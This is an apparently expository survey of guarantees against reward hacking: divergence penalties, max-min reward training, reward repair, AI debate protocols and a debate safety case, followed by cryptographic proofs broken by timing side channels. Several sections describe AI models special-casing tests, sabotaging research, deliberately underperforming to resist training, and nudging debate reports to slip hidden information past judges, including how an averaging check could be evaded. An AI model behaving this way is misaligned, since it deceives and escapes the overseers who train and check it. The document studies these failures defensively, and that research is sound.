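The guarantee also does not promise improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but no policy has a floor above zero. They also construct environments for every r in which maximising the floor leads to the best possible policy, so r alone does not determine whether maximising the floor will improve on the base policy. A developer can always meet the guarantee by leaving the base policy unchanged. A corollary shows that if the base policy is already close to the best possible, a policy with a floor of zero or more is at least as close, but few developers would be training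 in that case.

### The correlation nobody can see

A developer can measure the proxy gain and estimate the distance, but calculating r requires the true reward. For learned rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues offer a partial substitute for calculating r. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. Measuring that error also requires the true reward. In practice, developers compare the model with human ratings, but a rater who approves a special-cased program has made the same mistake as the proxy.

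Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the base policy's behaviour and computing a confidence interval for the correlation. With 100 labelled steps and a sample correlation of 0.5, the standard 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.63. In the example with χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, the floor is then between −0.4 and just above zero.

Rare cheating makes sampling much less reliable than this. Suppose the coding agent's base policy special-cases one test in a thousand and otherwise attempts repairs, 90% of which work. If the proxy gives 1 for each passed test and the true reward gives 1 for each working repair, their correlation is 0.994 under the base policy. A policy that always special-cases has a χ² divergence of 999 from the base policy and a proxy gain of 0.33 standard deviations. The theorem bounds its true loss at 3.00 standard deviations, and the actual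 loss is 2.99.

The theorem is right, and almost exact. But if the developer labels 100 steps, there is a 90% chance that none of them is a special case. The sample correlation is then 1, the penalty term vanishes, and the formula gives a true gain of 0.33 for a policy that never repairs anything. An error of 0.006 in r is enough to change the result from one that allows for a disaster to one that guarantees an improvement. The distance of 999 would still warn anyone who looked at it separately.

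### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

The case for χ² over KL is strongest when a reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Suppose its error exceeds any large number t on one in t³ of the base model's outputs, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. If a trained model produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model, the proxy return rises by about 10 or more, but the KL divergence is only 0.15. Errors above a million are rarer still, but if the trained model produces those 0.01% of the time, the proxy return rises by about 100 and the KL divergence falls to 0.003. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the true return hardly changes in either case.

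Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy return with almost no KL divergence and no more true reward than the base model. Light-tailed errors are less dangerous. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), the same proxy gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in the existing reward models they examined were consistent with light tails, but other sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors.

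χ² divergence rises steeply when a policy chases rare errors. In the first heavy-tailed example, √χ² is about 316 for a proxy gain of 10, and in the second it is about 100,000 for a gain of 100. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang et al., 2024) proposes the same idea for training directly on preference data. But the χ² bound depends on the proxy's standard deviation, which is infinite if errors above t occur as often as one time in t². In that case the theorem does not apply, and a developer could miss this because a finite sample always has a finite standard deviation.

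A limit on KL divergence does give a weaker guarantee. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a chatbot with a KL divergence of 0.02 from its base model can lose at most 0.1 in average true reward. This bound holds however large the proxy's errors are, but it still allows some loss.

In the human-feedback experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, the main advantage of χ² over KL was that it worked at more penalty strengths. It beat the base model at five of the nine strengths, covering a hundredfold range, while KL did so at two. They also had another language model compare replies with the base model's. At the best strengths, the median win rates were close, 52.8% for χ² and 51.5% for KL. But across five runs the χ² rate stayed between 52.0% and 54.0%, while one of the KL runs hacked its reward and won only 11.9%.

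### Training against the worst possible reward

Liu and colleagues start from the same definition and ask for more. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy on the base policy's behaviour, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This is a max-min problem: the policy maximises a return that an imagined opponent minimises by choosing the reward. Such problems are often hard, but here the opponent's best choice has an explicit formula, which leads to a new floor:

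T ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

In the earlier example, with χ² = 1 and P = 0.8, the floor rises from 0.25 to 0.28 for r = 0.8, and from −0.13 to −0.12 for r = 0.5. Some reward in the set produces exactly this worst case, so raising the floor further would require more assumptions about the true reward. For any policy with a proxy gain, the old and new floors cross zero at the same point, where P equals √((1 − r²)χ²), so the sharper theorem never certifies an improvement that the older one could not.

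The experiments compared four methods over five runs each. In the table, the base policy scores zero. The worst case is over all rewards with the correlation used in max-min training, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.7 for the pandemic.

| Training | Traffic, true reward | Traffic, worst case | Pandemic, true reward | Pandemic, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² penalty, original code | 16.91 | −19,600 | −1.04 | −5,310,000 |
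| χ² penalty, better discriminator | 10.26 | −13,500 | 1.18 | −4,460,000 |
| Max-min | 12.70 | −268 | 1.25 | −63 |
| Max-min, linear rewards | 16.46 | −11,900 | 3.65 | −682,000 |

In the traffic setting, max-min training improved the worst case enormously but somewhat lowered the true reward. Every worst case was still negative, as in the glucose, human-feedback and grid-world tests, so the theorem certified no gain for any of these policies. The base policy would have scored zero, so a max-min policy at −268 did worse on its own training objective than it would have with no training, which is another sign that the optimisation falls well short of what the theory assumes. The policies did improve the true reward in most cases, but the evidence for this comes from the tests, not the theorem.

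The worst cases also exclude behaviour that never appeared in the base policy's data, for which the opponent could make the reward arbitrarily low. In the traffic setting, the original χ² method's policy spent about 0.04% of its time on such behaviour, and the max-min policy spent none.

The linear version narrows the opponent's choice by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, with no negative weights. Against rewards built from the proxy's own features, the linear method's worst case was positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. These are real certificates if the assumption holds. But in both settings the proxy omits a feature of the true reward, commuting time for traffic and political cost for the pandemic. When Liu and colleagues let the opponent use the true reward's features, the worst cases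 fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The certificates failed because of these omissions, which are one of the most common flaws in a proxy.

The method still needs a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst case, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose. Their procedure tunes the training but gives no evidence about the real correlation. In the traffic setting, max-min policies fell below the base policy's true reward at seven of the nine values tried, including 0.1 and 0.2, even though assuming too low a value should limit improvement without reducing safety. They propose minimising the largest regret over all values of r, which would remove the need to pick one, but leave this to future work.

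### Repairing the proxy

Staying close to the base policy has little value if that policy is poor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects the proxy reward instead of keeping the new policy close to a reference policy, which it uses only for comparison. The method trains a policy on the current proxy, collects runs from it and from the reference policy, and asks a person which run in each pair is better. A network then learns a correction to add to the proxy, and the cycle repeats. In the traffic example, a person would see the blocked slip road next to ordinary driving and prefer the ordinary driving.

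A preference alone does not determine the correction, since either raising the better run's reward or lowering the worse run's could satisfy it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the worse run's reward because they think most reward hacking comes from proxies that score bad behaviour too highly. Their training loss penalises any correction to runs that the proxy already ranked correctly. For pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, the loss penalises corrections to the preferred run. Both penalties fade over the rounds, so the method can still learn other corrections if they are wrong about this.

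The accompanying theorem shows that regret, the total shortfall in true return compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. This is more ambitious than a floor at the level of the base policy, because it measures performance against the best policy available. It is also weaker in one respect, since individual rounds may go badly, and early policies can hack the uncorrected proxy while people are still supplying the comparisons. Such failures may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road.

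The theorem holds for environments with finitely many situations and actions, where the true return is a weighted sum of known features of a run. Its guarantee matches, up to constants, the best-known one for an earlier method that learns from preferences without a proxy, so the theorem establishes no advantage from starting with a proxy. In experiments, however, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, and needed far fewer preferences. The guarantee applies to a variant that deliberately explores policies whose value is still uncertain. The theorem gives no bound for the general method, which can skip that exploration and represents its correction with a neural network.

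## Guarantees that rest on the equilibrium of a training game

The methods so far need a person who can recognise good work, either to label a sample of a trusted policy's behaviour or to say which of two runs is better. Someone who cannot follow a 20,000-line change to a program can do neither. Debate is a proposal for training models on tasks that people cannot judge directly. One model does the work, a second looks for flaws in it, and the two argue until they have narrowed their disagreement to something small enough for a person to settle. The proxy reward is the score for winning or losing.

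A guarantee for debate is a theorem about the game's equilibria, the states in which neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. If the first model answers correctly in every equilibrium, training that reaches an equilibrium produces a model that answers correctly. Reward hacking here would mean winning debates with wrong answers.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes such a debate. One model, the coder, writes a pull request (a set of proposed changes to a program), and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The coder traces the function step by step to defend it, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can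 quickly check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

In principle the judge has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation of about a million simple logical steps. The first debater writes down the result of every step, and the second names one that is wrong, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads 23 bits in all: those 20, the result of that step and its two inputs. But the proof assumes all-powerful debaters, who can find any flaw that exists.

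### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose that Alice, the first debater, claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Both debaters know that Alice has made a false claim somewhere, and Bob has to say where. Whichever range he picks, Alice splits it into smaller ones. Eventually the judge checks a single number, almost certainly finds that it is not a factor, and awards the debate to Alice.

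This is an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know it contains a flaw, but neither can find it in a feasible amount of computing time. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters. Training on such a game would reward models for hiding their flaws well. A protocol from 2024 avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in advance. For a pull request, she would have to document every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible objection, which would bring back most of the work debate was supposed to save.

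### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras changed Bob's task. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. For the pull request, a debate goes like this:

1. Alice submits the code and claims that it works. Bob estimates the probability that it does, say 50%.
2. Alice declares that this estimate is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks her claim into subclaims, such as "the new function rounds prices correctly", and offers tests as evidence. An agreed rule determines how the subclaims settle the main claim.
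3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, taking the earlier ones into account.
4. The protocol compares Bob's new estimates with his old one. If the new ones imply that the code works with a probability of 90%, and Alice had declared 50% too low, she gains 0.4 times the stake for that round, on average. If she had declared it too high, she loses the same amount.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues on that. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

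Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small initial reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate, which gives her an incentive to be believable.

An honest Alice needs her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its subclaims shift the probability of its conclusion by at most ρ × ε. Suppose that ρ is 4 and that Bob gives a 60% probability that the code works when it certainly does, an error of 40 points. If his estimates for the subclaims are consistent with 60%, at least one of them must be wrong by 10 points or more, and Alice picks that one. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level, so a 10-point error at this level is worth as much to her as the 40-point error was at the level above. If Bob switches to accurate estimates at some level, he contradicts himself and is penalised at that level.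 If he never switches, the human judgement reveals his error.

Now suppose Alice is dishonest. One of the ten parts of her code has a bug, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being faulty. Over many such debates, one in ten of the parts Alice picks is faulty, so she cannot gain by disputing his estimate. Bob also rates the whole pull request as unlikely to work, so she usually loses the opening reward.

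### What the two theorems promise

The main theorem has two halves, and the bounds given here are from a July 2026 revision that corrected an error in the original version. One half, completeness, covers questions on which Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable at each of its d levels. On these questions, an honest Alice gets an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power Bob has.

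Soundness says that for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob can keep her average payoff below

c/ρ^(d+1) + η

where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. This half does not need stability. On questions without a stable argument an honest Alice may lose, but wrong answers don't become profitable.

Together these give a statement about equilibria in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can. If Alice has correct and stable arguments on all but a small share of questions, she answers nearly all questions correctly at equilibrium. When each of the two conditions fails on at most 1% of questions, her error rate is below 5%. This bound is an average over questions, so it guarantees nothing about any particular pull request.

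The margins are very small, though. With ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest Alice earns as little as 1/4,096 per debate, while the stake at the last level is 1. The 5% figure requires training to come so close to equilibrium that neither player could gain more than about 2.4 millionths by switching strategy.

Bob's computing needs are another weak point. The bound on them grows only in proportion to the length of the question, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues call his effort comparable to Alice's. But the bound also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level, so each additional subclaim multiplies the bound by about eight. With ten subclaims, that factor alone is about a billion.

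The proof also doesn't provide a way to find this Bob. It starts him with uniform guesses and corrects them wherever Alice's strategy could distinguish them from the truth. A limited number of corrections is enough, so a fairly small Bob exists. But making the corrections requires the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run the procedure. Ordinary training would have to find an equally good Bob another way. They suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something near his best response.

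Stability is also hard to achieve for software. If a program works only when all of its 100 parts work, ρ is 100, because an error of one percentage point on each part can add up to 100 points on the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice could offer overlapping evidence for each claim, such as several tests of the same behaviour, and let the majority decide. This makes the argument stable, but safety then depends on the pieces of evidence being independent, which the protocol does not check. Several tests are not independent evidence if an agent passes them all by special-casing them.

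### A protocol with random spot checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol that removes several of these weaknesses. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses at once, or picks one of her subclaims at random and continues the debate there.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 published papers on a question support her conclusion, and therefore that most do. If most do not, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Checking one of the 66 papers at random would then reveal a false claim about a quarter of the time. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, one false claim could be enough to make her majority claim false, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol rejects arguments that can fail because of a single false claim.

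For other rules for combining subclaims, Bob solves a small optimisation problem to decide how often to pick each subclaim. If the argument passes the fragility check, his pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of falling in any given set of errors that could overturn the conclusion. After d levels, he catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, and the guarantee holds for each question separately. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

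With ρ = 4 and five levels, one debate still has only a 1 in 1,024 guaranteed chance of catching a false answer, and raising that guarantee to 95% takes about 3,100 debates. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion endpoints of a full tree with 99 subclaims at every node. But Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. In this example, any checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 922 human judgements if the questions at the endpoints are all different.

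*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a simpler experiment, with one persuader and no opposing debater. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, decided whether to accept them. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the answers when Sonnet simply argued for a plausible one, and 9.1% when Sonnet argued more strategically. According to the paper, these rates do not estimate how often the best possible deceiver would succeed.

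### From an equilibrium to a safety case

Even a perfect theorem about debate would not show that a particular model is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at AISI, sets out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given use. The sketch concerns an agent that does AI research inside a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours and returns a paper, and then they reset the data centre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

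The case is a chain of four claims, each of which mixes mathematics with evidence of other kinds.

| Claim | What mathematics could show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model has become good at the game | Good strategies exist at an affordable computing cost | Training has found them and left no better strategy untried |
| Good play implies few dishonest answers | Debate gives nearly the same result as examining every possible argument | Examining every argument, with human judgement at the ends, would mostly give the truth |
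| The error rate holds in deployment | Continued training limits the total loss | Retraining is frequent enough and reaches every copy |
| The use tolerates that error rate | How many bad actions to expect in a run | How many bad actions it takes to do serious harm |

The debate theorems belong mainly to the first two rows. For the second claim, people's random mistakes should average out over training, but a bias they share would not. Alice might also use a word in two senses, such as "tested" to mean "has a test" in one subclaim and "passes its tests" in another, and a judge who sees only one subclaim will not notice.

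Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. In practice a model would imitate the human judges, so the case must also assume that the imitation is faithful and that the agent cannot tamper with the model.

The third claim relies on developers continuing to retrain the agent while it is in use, based on the results of debates about its answers and actions. This only helps in a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions between updates can do little damage. If the reward were perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system would grow only with the square root of the number of decisions. A persistent error rate adds a loss proportional to that number.

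For the fourth claim, suppose that a run contains 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and successful sabotage takes ten bad actions. A model could have that error rate by taking one bad action in every run, or by taking 100 in one run out of a hundred and none in the rest. The second pattern includes enough bad actions in a single run for sabotage to succeed, so the developer needs a limit on errors within each run as well as on the average. Buhl and colleagues do assume the worst about the harm each error causes, and they require that separate runs cannot coordinate.

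They do not think a developer could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. The largest gap they identify for the first claim is that a model may never try some important strategies during training.

### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scores well when a model tries it. If Bob knows a winning counterargument but never uses it, training cannot reinforce it. His score levels off just as it would at equilibrium, so a developer cannot tell the two cases apart from the curve. The theorems compare each debater's strategy with every alternative available to it, including those never tried in training.

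A model may avoid such behaviour deliberately. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) define exploration hacking as strategically altering exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. They built test models that deliberately underperformed at selected tasks, then tried to train the ability back into them. Some of the models resisted this training while still performing well on other tasks. Current frontier models reasoned about holding back without special preparation, provided they had enough information about their training, but reasoning about it is much easier than doing it throughout a training run.

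Countermeasures worked fairly well. Monitor models could recognise the underperforming models, and fine-tuning on correct examples quickly restored the hidden ability. However, Jang and colleagues note that their test models reasoned explicitly about underperforming, which made them easier to catch. Correct examples may also be unavailable in a debate about a question that no person can answer.

Buhl and colleagues want the safety case to include an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater, Alice, and train the other, Bob, further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob was probably already near his best response. But if both debaters are copies of one model with the same hidden aim, the extra training could fail for the same reason as the original training. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet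 knows how to get a robust exploration guarantee.

### Harm through the choice among good answers

A model can also play the game perfectly and still do harm, because most open-ended tasks have many answers that score well. Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the exploitable-search problem in *Unexploitable search*. A coding agent might always choose a program that passes review but leaves an opening for a later attack. No single choice lowers its reward, but the openings accumulate over many tasks.

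Debate leaves this kind of freedom even to an honest debater, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. They study the 2024 protocol, in which Alice reports a probability for each step of a computation and Bob challenges reports that are too far off. Honest estimates are noisy, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors. Within that tolerance, Alice can shift all her reports slightly upwards if some hidden fact is true and slightly downwards if it is false. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for instance, a debater could be right about the danger while hinting throughout that the owner had neglected maintenance.

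Even for computations that are not very sensitive to such errors, a shift of up to 1/2,400 barely affects Alice's chance of winning. The information she conveys grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, so conveying a yes-or-no fact with a shift that small takes roughly six million steps. Holland and colleagues propose also letting Bob challenge the average deviation over a window of recent steps. With this check, an honest Alice with a correct claim wins at least 3/5 of the time, and an Alice whose constant shift is large enough for the window to detect wins at most 1/150 of the time. The window must be longer than 256 steps to catch any shift that the original protocol reliably let through. Because the check averages upward and downward deviations, Alice could evade it by alternating between them in a pattern the recipient knows.

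Pfau and Irving try to remove the freedom itself by making the model choose unpredictably. They considered simply rewarding variety, but a coding agent can produce endless variety by renaming variables. Instead, they propose a game for each task:

1. Bob secretly chooses a classifier, a rule that labels some possible outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output without seeing the rule.
3. If the rule does not label her output evil, she wins.
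4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and is not evil under his rule.

Suppose four programs pass every check and two of them contain a backdoor. If Alice always submitted the same backdoored program, Bob could choose a rule that accepts only one of the others, and she would always lose. At equilibrium, Bob accepts one program at random and labels the other three evil, and Alice picks among all four with equal probability. Half of her submissions therefore contain no backdoor, whatever her secret aim.

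Pfau and Irving call a one-half chance of a good output their weak goal, and they offer it only as a starting point. To reach it in general, they assume symmetric solutions, meaning that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar score, such as the same program with the backdoor removed. The assumption has to be a little stronger than that, with a different good output for each bad one. If removing the backdoor from ten programs gives the same clean program each time, and Alice chooses evenly among the eleven, she submits the clean one only one time in eleven.

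The equilibrium also assumes unlimited computing power, because Alice has to sample evenly from every output that scores well. To make the game practical, Pfau and Irving would limit Bob to rules that a short prompt can express, which would exclude irrelevant details such as variable names. A commenter called Ryan objected that this limit could make matters worse, because if the available rules mostly detect evil outputs, Bob can reverse them and label the good outputs evil. Alice would then keep losing if she were always good, so the game would push her towards being bad about half the time.

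The authors replied that good outputs far outnumber bad ones among those that score well, so an Alice who always produces good outputs is already close to choosing evenly among the high-scoring ones. Against her, Bob would do best with narrow rules unrelated to safety, such as requiring a solution to draw on a particular paper. They accepted that making bad outputs rare would take a very strong assumption about the available rules, and doubted that this assumption holds for backdoors in code. They hope that a model with a secret aim would find it hard to choose flaws that all serve that aim.

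Ryan was not persuaded and preferred to use a KL penalty to keep the model close to how a person would continue the same work. The game's designers replied that this would need a continuing supply of human work and would limit the model to near human ability. To test their game, they suggested first teaching a model to write code with vulnerabilities, then training it on the game and measuring how quickly the vulnerabilities disappear.

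## How side channels and simplified models undid proofs in cryptography

Since 2001, cryptographers have had to ask whether real web encryption matches the models in their theorems. Twice they proved a widely used encryption method secure, and both times a practical attack exploited something the proof had left out.

### How a browser protects a message

Browsers and web servers encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security), whose early versions were called SSL. In the method the two proofs cover, the sender prepares each message in three steps, first calculating a tag from the message and a secret key. The receiver, who has the same key, recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ, which exposes any tampering.

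The second step is padding, because the cipher works on blocks of a fixed size. A 25-byte message and its 20-byte tag need three more bytes to fill three 16-byte blocks. TLS requires each of these bytes to hold the number 2, one less than the number of padding bytes, and the receiver checks this before removing them.

Finally, the sender encrypts the blocks using cipher block chaining (CBC), which mixes each block with the encrypted form of the previous one so that identical blocks look different. The first block is mixed with a starting value instead.

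### The 2001 proof and the missing padding

Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, asked whether it was safe to add the tag before encrypting. IPSec, which protects traffic between networks, instead encrypts the message first and calculates the tag from the encrypted text. Krawczyk and Ran Canetti had already proved that IPSec's order is secure with any secure cipher and any secure tag.

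Krawczyk found a counterexample for the order used in TLS. His cipher writes each 0 as 00 and each 1 as either 01 or 10, then encrypts this so that flipping an encrypted bit flips the same bit of the decrypted text. If an attacker flips both bits of a pair, 01 becomes 10, which still stands for 1, so the receiver accepts the message. But 00 becomes 11, which is not a valid pair, so the receiver rejects it. The attacker learns one bit of the text from the receiver's reaction, although the cipher on its own has perfect secrecy.

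Krawczyk then proved that the TLS order is secure with CBC, and concluded in his abstract that current implementations using it "are safe". But the theorem covers only messages that fill a whole number of blocks, with a tag of exactly one block, a fresh random starting value and no padding. Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton noted in *Tag Size Does Matter* (2011) that this combination does not occur in TLS.

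Krawczyk's model left out padding and, with it, a way for the receiver to reveal information. In the model, the receiver rejects an altered message because its tag is wrong. An attacker can predict that rejection, so they learn nothing from it. Padding adds a second reason for rejection, and which reason applies depends on the hidden text.

Krawczyk himself came close to identifying this problem. His counterexample relies on the receiver's reaction, and he mentioned padding as a reason designers encode text before encrypting it. He also warned that his positive result was fragile and that seemingly innocuous changes to the encryption could be fatal. The abstract's sentence about current implementations includes none of these warnings.

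### Two kinds of rejection, two milliseconds apart

In 2002, Serge Vaudenay showed that an attacker who can tell a padding error from a tag error can decrypt messages. With CBC, an attacker can predictably change the end of the decrypted text without knowing what it contains. The attacker learns one yes-or-no fact about the text from each rejection, and can recover the text from enough of them.

*Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* (Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues, 2003) showed that a TLS server's response time revealed whether a message's padding was valid, despite measures that seemed to prevent this. TLS encrypts its error messages and ends the session after the first error, and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had reported padding and tag errors in the same way since December 2001. But a server checked the tag only if the padding was good, so it took longer to respond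 to a tag error than to a padding error. Sending the longest messages that TLS allows increased the difference to about two milliseconds, with average response times of 21.6 milliseconds after a padding error and 23.6 after a tag error.

Because every error ended the session, the attack needed a secret that was sent repeatedly. Canvel and colleagues targeted the password of an email program that logged in separately for each folder whenever it checked for mail. If the password was an eight-character word from a dictionary of about 713,000, the attacker needed 166 sessions for a 50% chance of finding it. With five folders and a check every minute, that takes about half an hour. The attacker had to be close to the server because a longer route would have added more noise to the timing.

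Krawczyk's theorem still held, because it did not cover messages with padding. In *Provable Security in the Real World* (2011), Degabriele, Paterson and Watson judged the proof "mathematically correct" but the model inaccurate. Koblitz and Menezes quote the passage.

### The repair and the second proof

An obvious repair is to check the tag even when the padding is wrong. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.1* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2006) made this part of the standard. But if the padding is invalid, the receiver can't tell where the message ends and the tag begins. The standard recommended assuming there was no padding, which leaves slightly more data to check and can take slightly longer. Dierks and Rescorla acknowledged this "small timing channel" but wrote that it was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

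Version 1.1 also required a fresh starting value for every message, as in Krawczyk's model. Version 1.0 had reused the last encrypted block of the previous message as the starting value, which an attacker could see in advance. Many websites and browsers still used version 1.0 in 2011, when Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo exploited this second difference between the model and the protocol in an attack called BEAST.

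In the same year, Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton published a proof for a much more realistic model. It included the padding that TLS uses, tags that run across block boundaries, and senders who add extra padding to hide a message's length. These details made the proof harder, and working on it exposed a flaw. If a message, its tag and one byte of padding fit into a single block, and the sender adds more padding than necessary, an attacker can distinguish an encrypted "YES" from an encrypted "NO". The ordinary tags in TLS are too long for this attack, but an extension to the standard allowed tags of only 10 bytes. The researchers knew of no software that was vulnerable yet, and they contacted the people responsible for the standard.

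Paterson and colleagues proved that, for longer tags, TLS protects the content of messages and, as far as the padding allows, their length. The theorem assumes that the receiver never reveals why it rejected a message, either through the error or its timing. They stated this assumption and noted that the standard required every implementation to meet it. But the standard's advice on handling bad padding left a small timing difference, so software could follow the advice and still violate the assumption.

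In a talk early in 2012, Shrimpton asked whether TLS was provably secure. According to the Bristol Cryptography Blog's *A long answer to the simple question, "Is TLS provably secure?"* (2012), the answer was yes with three caveats, and the first was that it depended on the right model.

### A tenth of a microsecond

A year later, Paterson, who had co-written the proof, helped to break the protocol. *Lucky Thirteen*, by AlFardan and Paterson, showed that attackers could exploit the timing difference that the standard had dismissed. To calculate a tag, the receiver uses a hash function that processes its input in 64-byte chunks. Removing a byte or two of padding usually leaves the number of chunks unchanged, but at certain message lengths it reduces the number by one, which saves a few hundred processor cycles, or roughly a tenth of a microsecond. The attack is named after the 13 bytes of header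 that enter the calculation and happen to put a chunk boundary where an attacker can use it.

Network noise hides a difference this small, so the attacker has to average over many attempts. In the basic version, an attacker on the same local network as the target needed about 8.4 million sessions to recover one block of text. With malicious code in the victim's browser, the attacker could recover a login cookie using about 8,200 sessions per byte. AlFardan and Paterson did not think the attack endangered ordinary users in that form, though they expected it to improve. It was already practical against a variant of TLS that is used for applications such as voice calls and games and does not have to end a session after an error. Another research group had noticed the same difference in 2012 and judged it too small to measure over a network.

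AlFardan and Paterson wrote that their attacks "do not contradict" the 2011 theorem but "relativize" its applicability to practice. Koblitz and Menezes put this more bluntly, saying that the theorem does not apply to practice. They were right about the software of early 2013, since none of the implementations that AlFardan and Paterson examined handled decryption completely correctly. But the theorem's assumption is explicit, so programmers could see what they had to make true for the theorem to become relevant again.

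Achieving it was difficult. Random delays hardly help, because an attacker can average them out over more attempts. AlFardan and Paterson wrote a more careful decryption routine, which reduced the time difference in one test from about 8,500 processor cycles to 1,100 but did not eliminate it. OpenSSL's more thorough repair took around 500 lines of new code. ImperialViolet (2013), a blog that explained the repair, warned against removing only the more obvious leaks and hoping the rest were too small to matter.

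In June 2015, Amazon released s2n, a new TLS library with about 6,000 lines of code, compared with OpenSSL's 70,000. Three outside teams had reviewed it before release, but Albrecht and Paterson found in *Lucky Microseconds* that it was vulnerable to a variant of the Lucky 13 timing attack.

### A different method in TLS 1.3

The lasting solution was to stop using the construction, as Paterson and colleagues had recommended in 2011. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped CBC. According to the current text of the standard, the IETF's *RFC 9846* (2026), all the remaining ciphers use authenticated encryption, which combines secrecy and protection against tampering in a single algorithm. The receiver checks that a message is genuine before interpreting its contents, so an altered message can now fail in only one way.

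This type of cipher had been available since TLS 1.2, but in January 2013 only 11.4% of 200,000 surveyed websites supported that version. The other sites could not switch to it to avoid the attack on CBC. AlFardan and Paterson cautioned that changing the cipher could not rule out mistakes in the software, and that they knew of no detailed study of side channels in TLS implementations of the new ciphers. TLS 1.3 still allows padding to hide the length of a message, and in March 2018 its designers were discussing a possible timing attack on that padding (Gillmor, 2018).

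### Half of a point in Bluetooth

The TLS proofs left out details of how messages fit into blocks and how software handles errors. In a proof about Bluetooth, the short-range radio link between devices such as phones and headsets, the model changed one line of the protocol itself. This account follows Koblitz and Menezes.

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key by exchanging points on an elliptic curve, each with an x and a y coordinate. Each device multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number. Both get the same result and derive the key from it. An intruder could replace the points in transit, so each device also displays a six-digit check value calculated from the exchange, and the owner confirms that the two values match.

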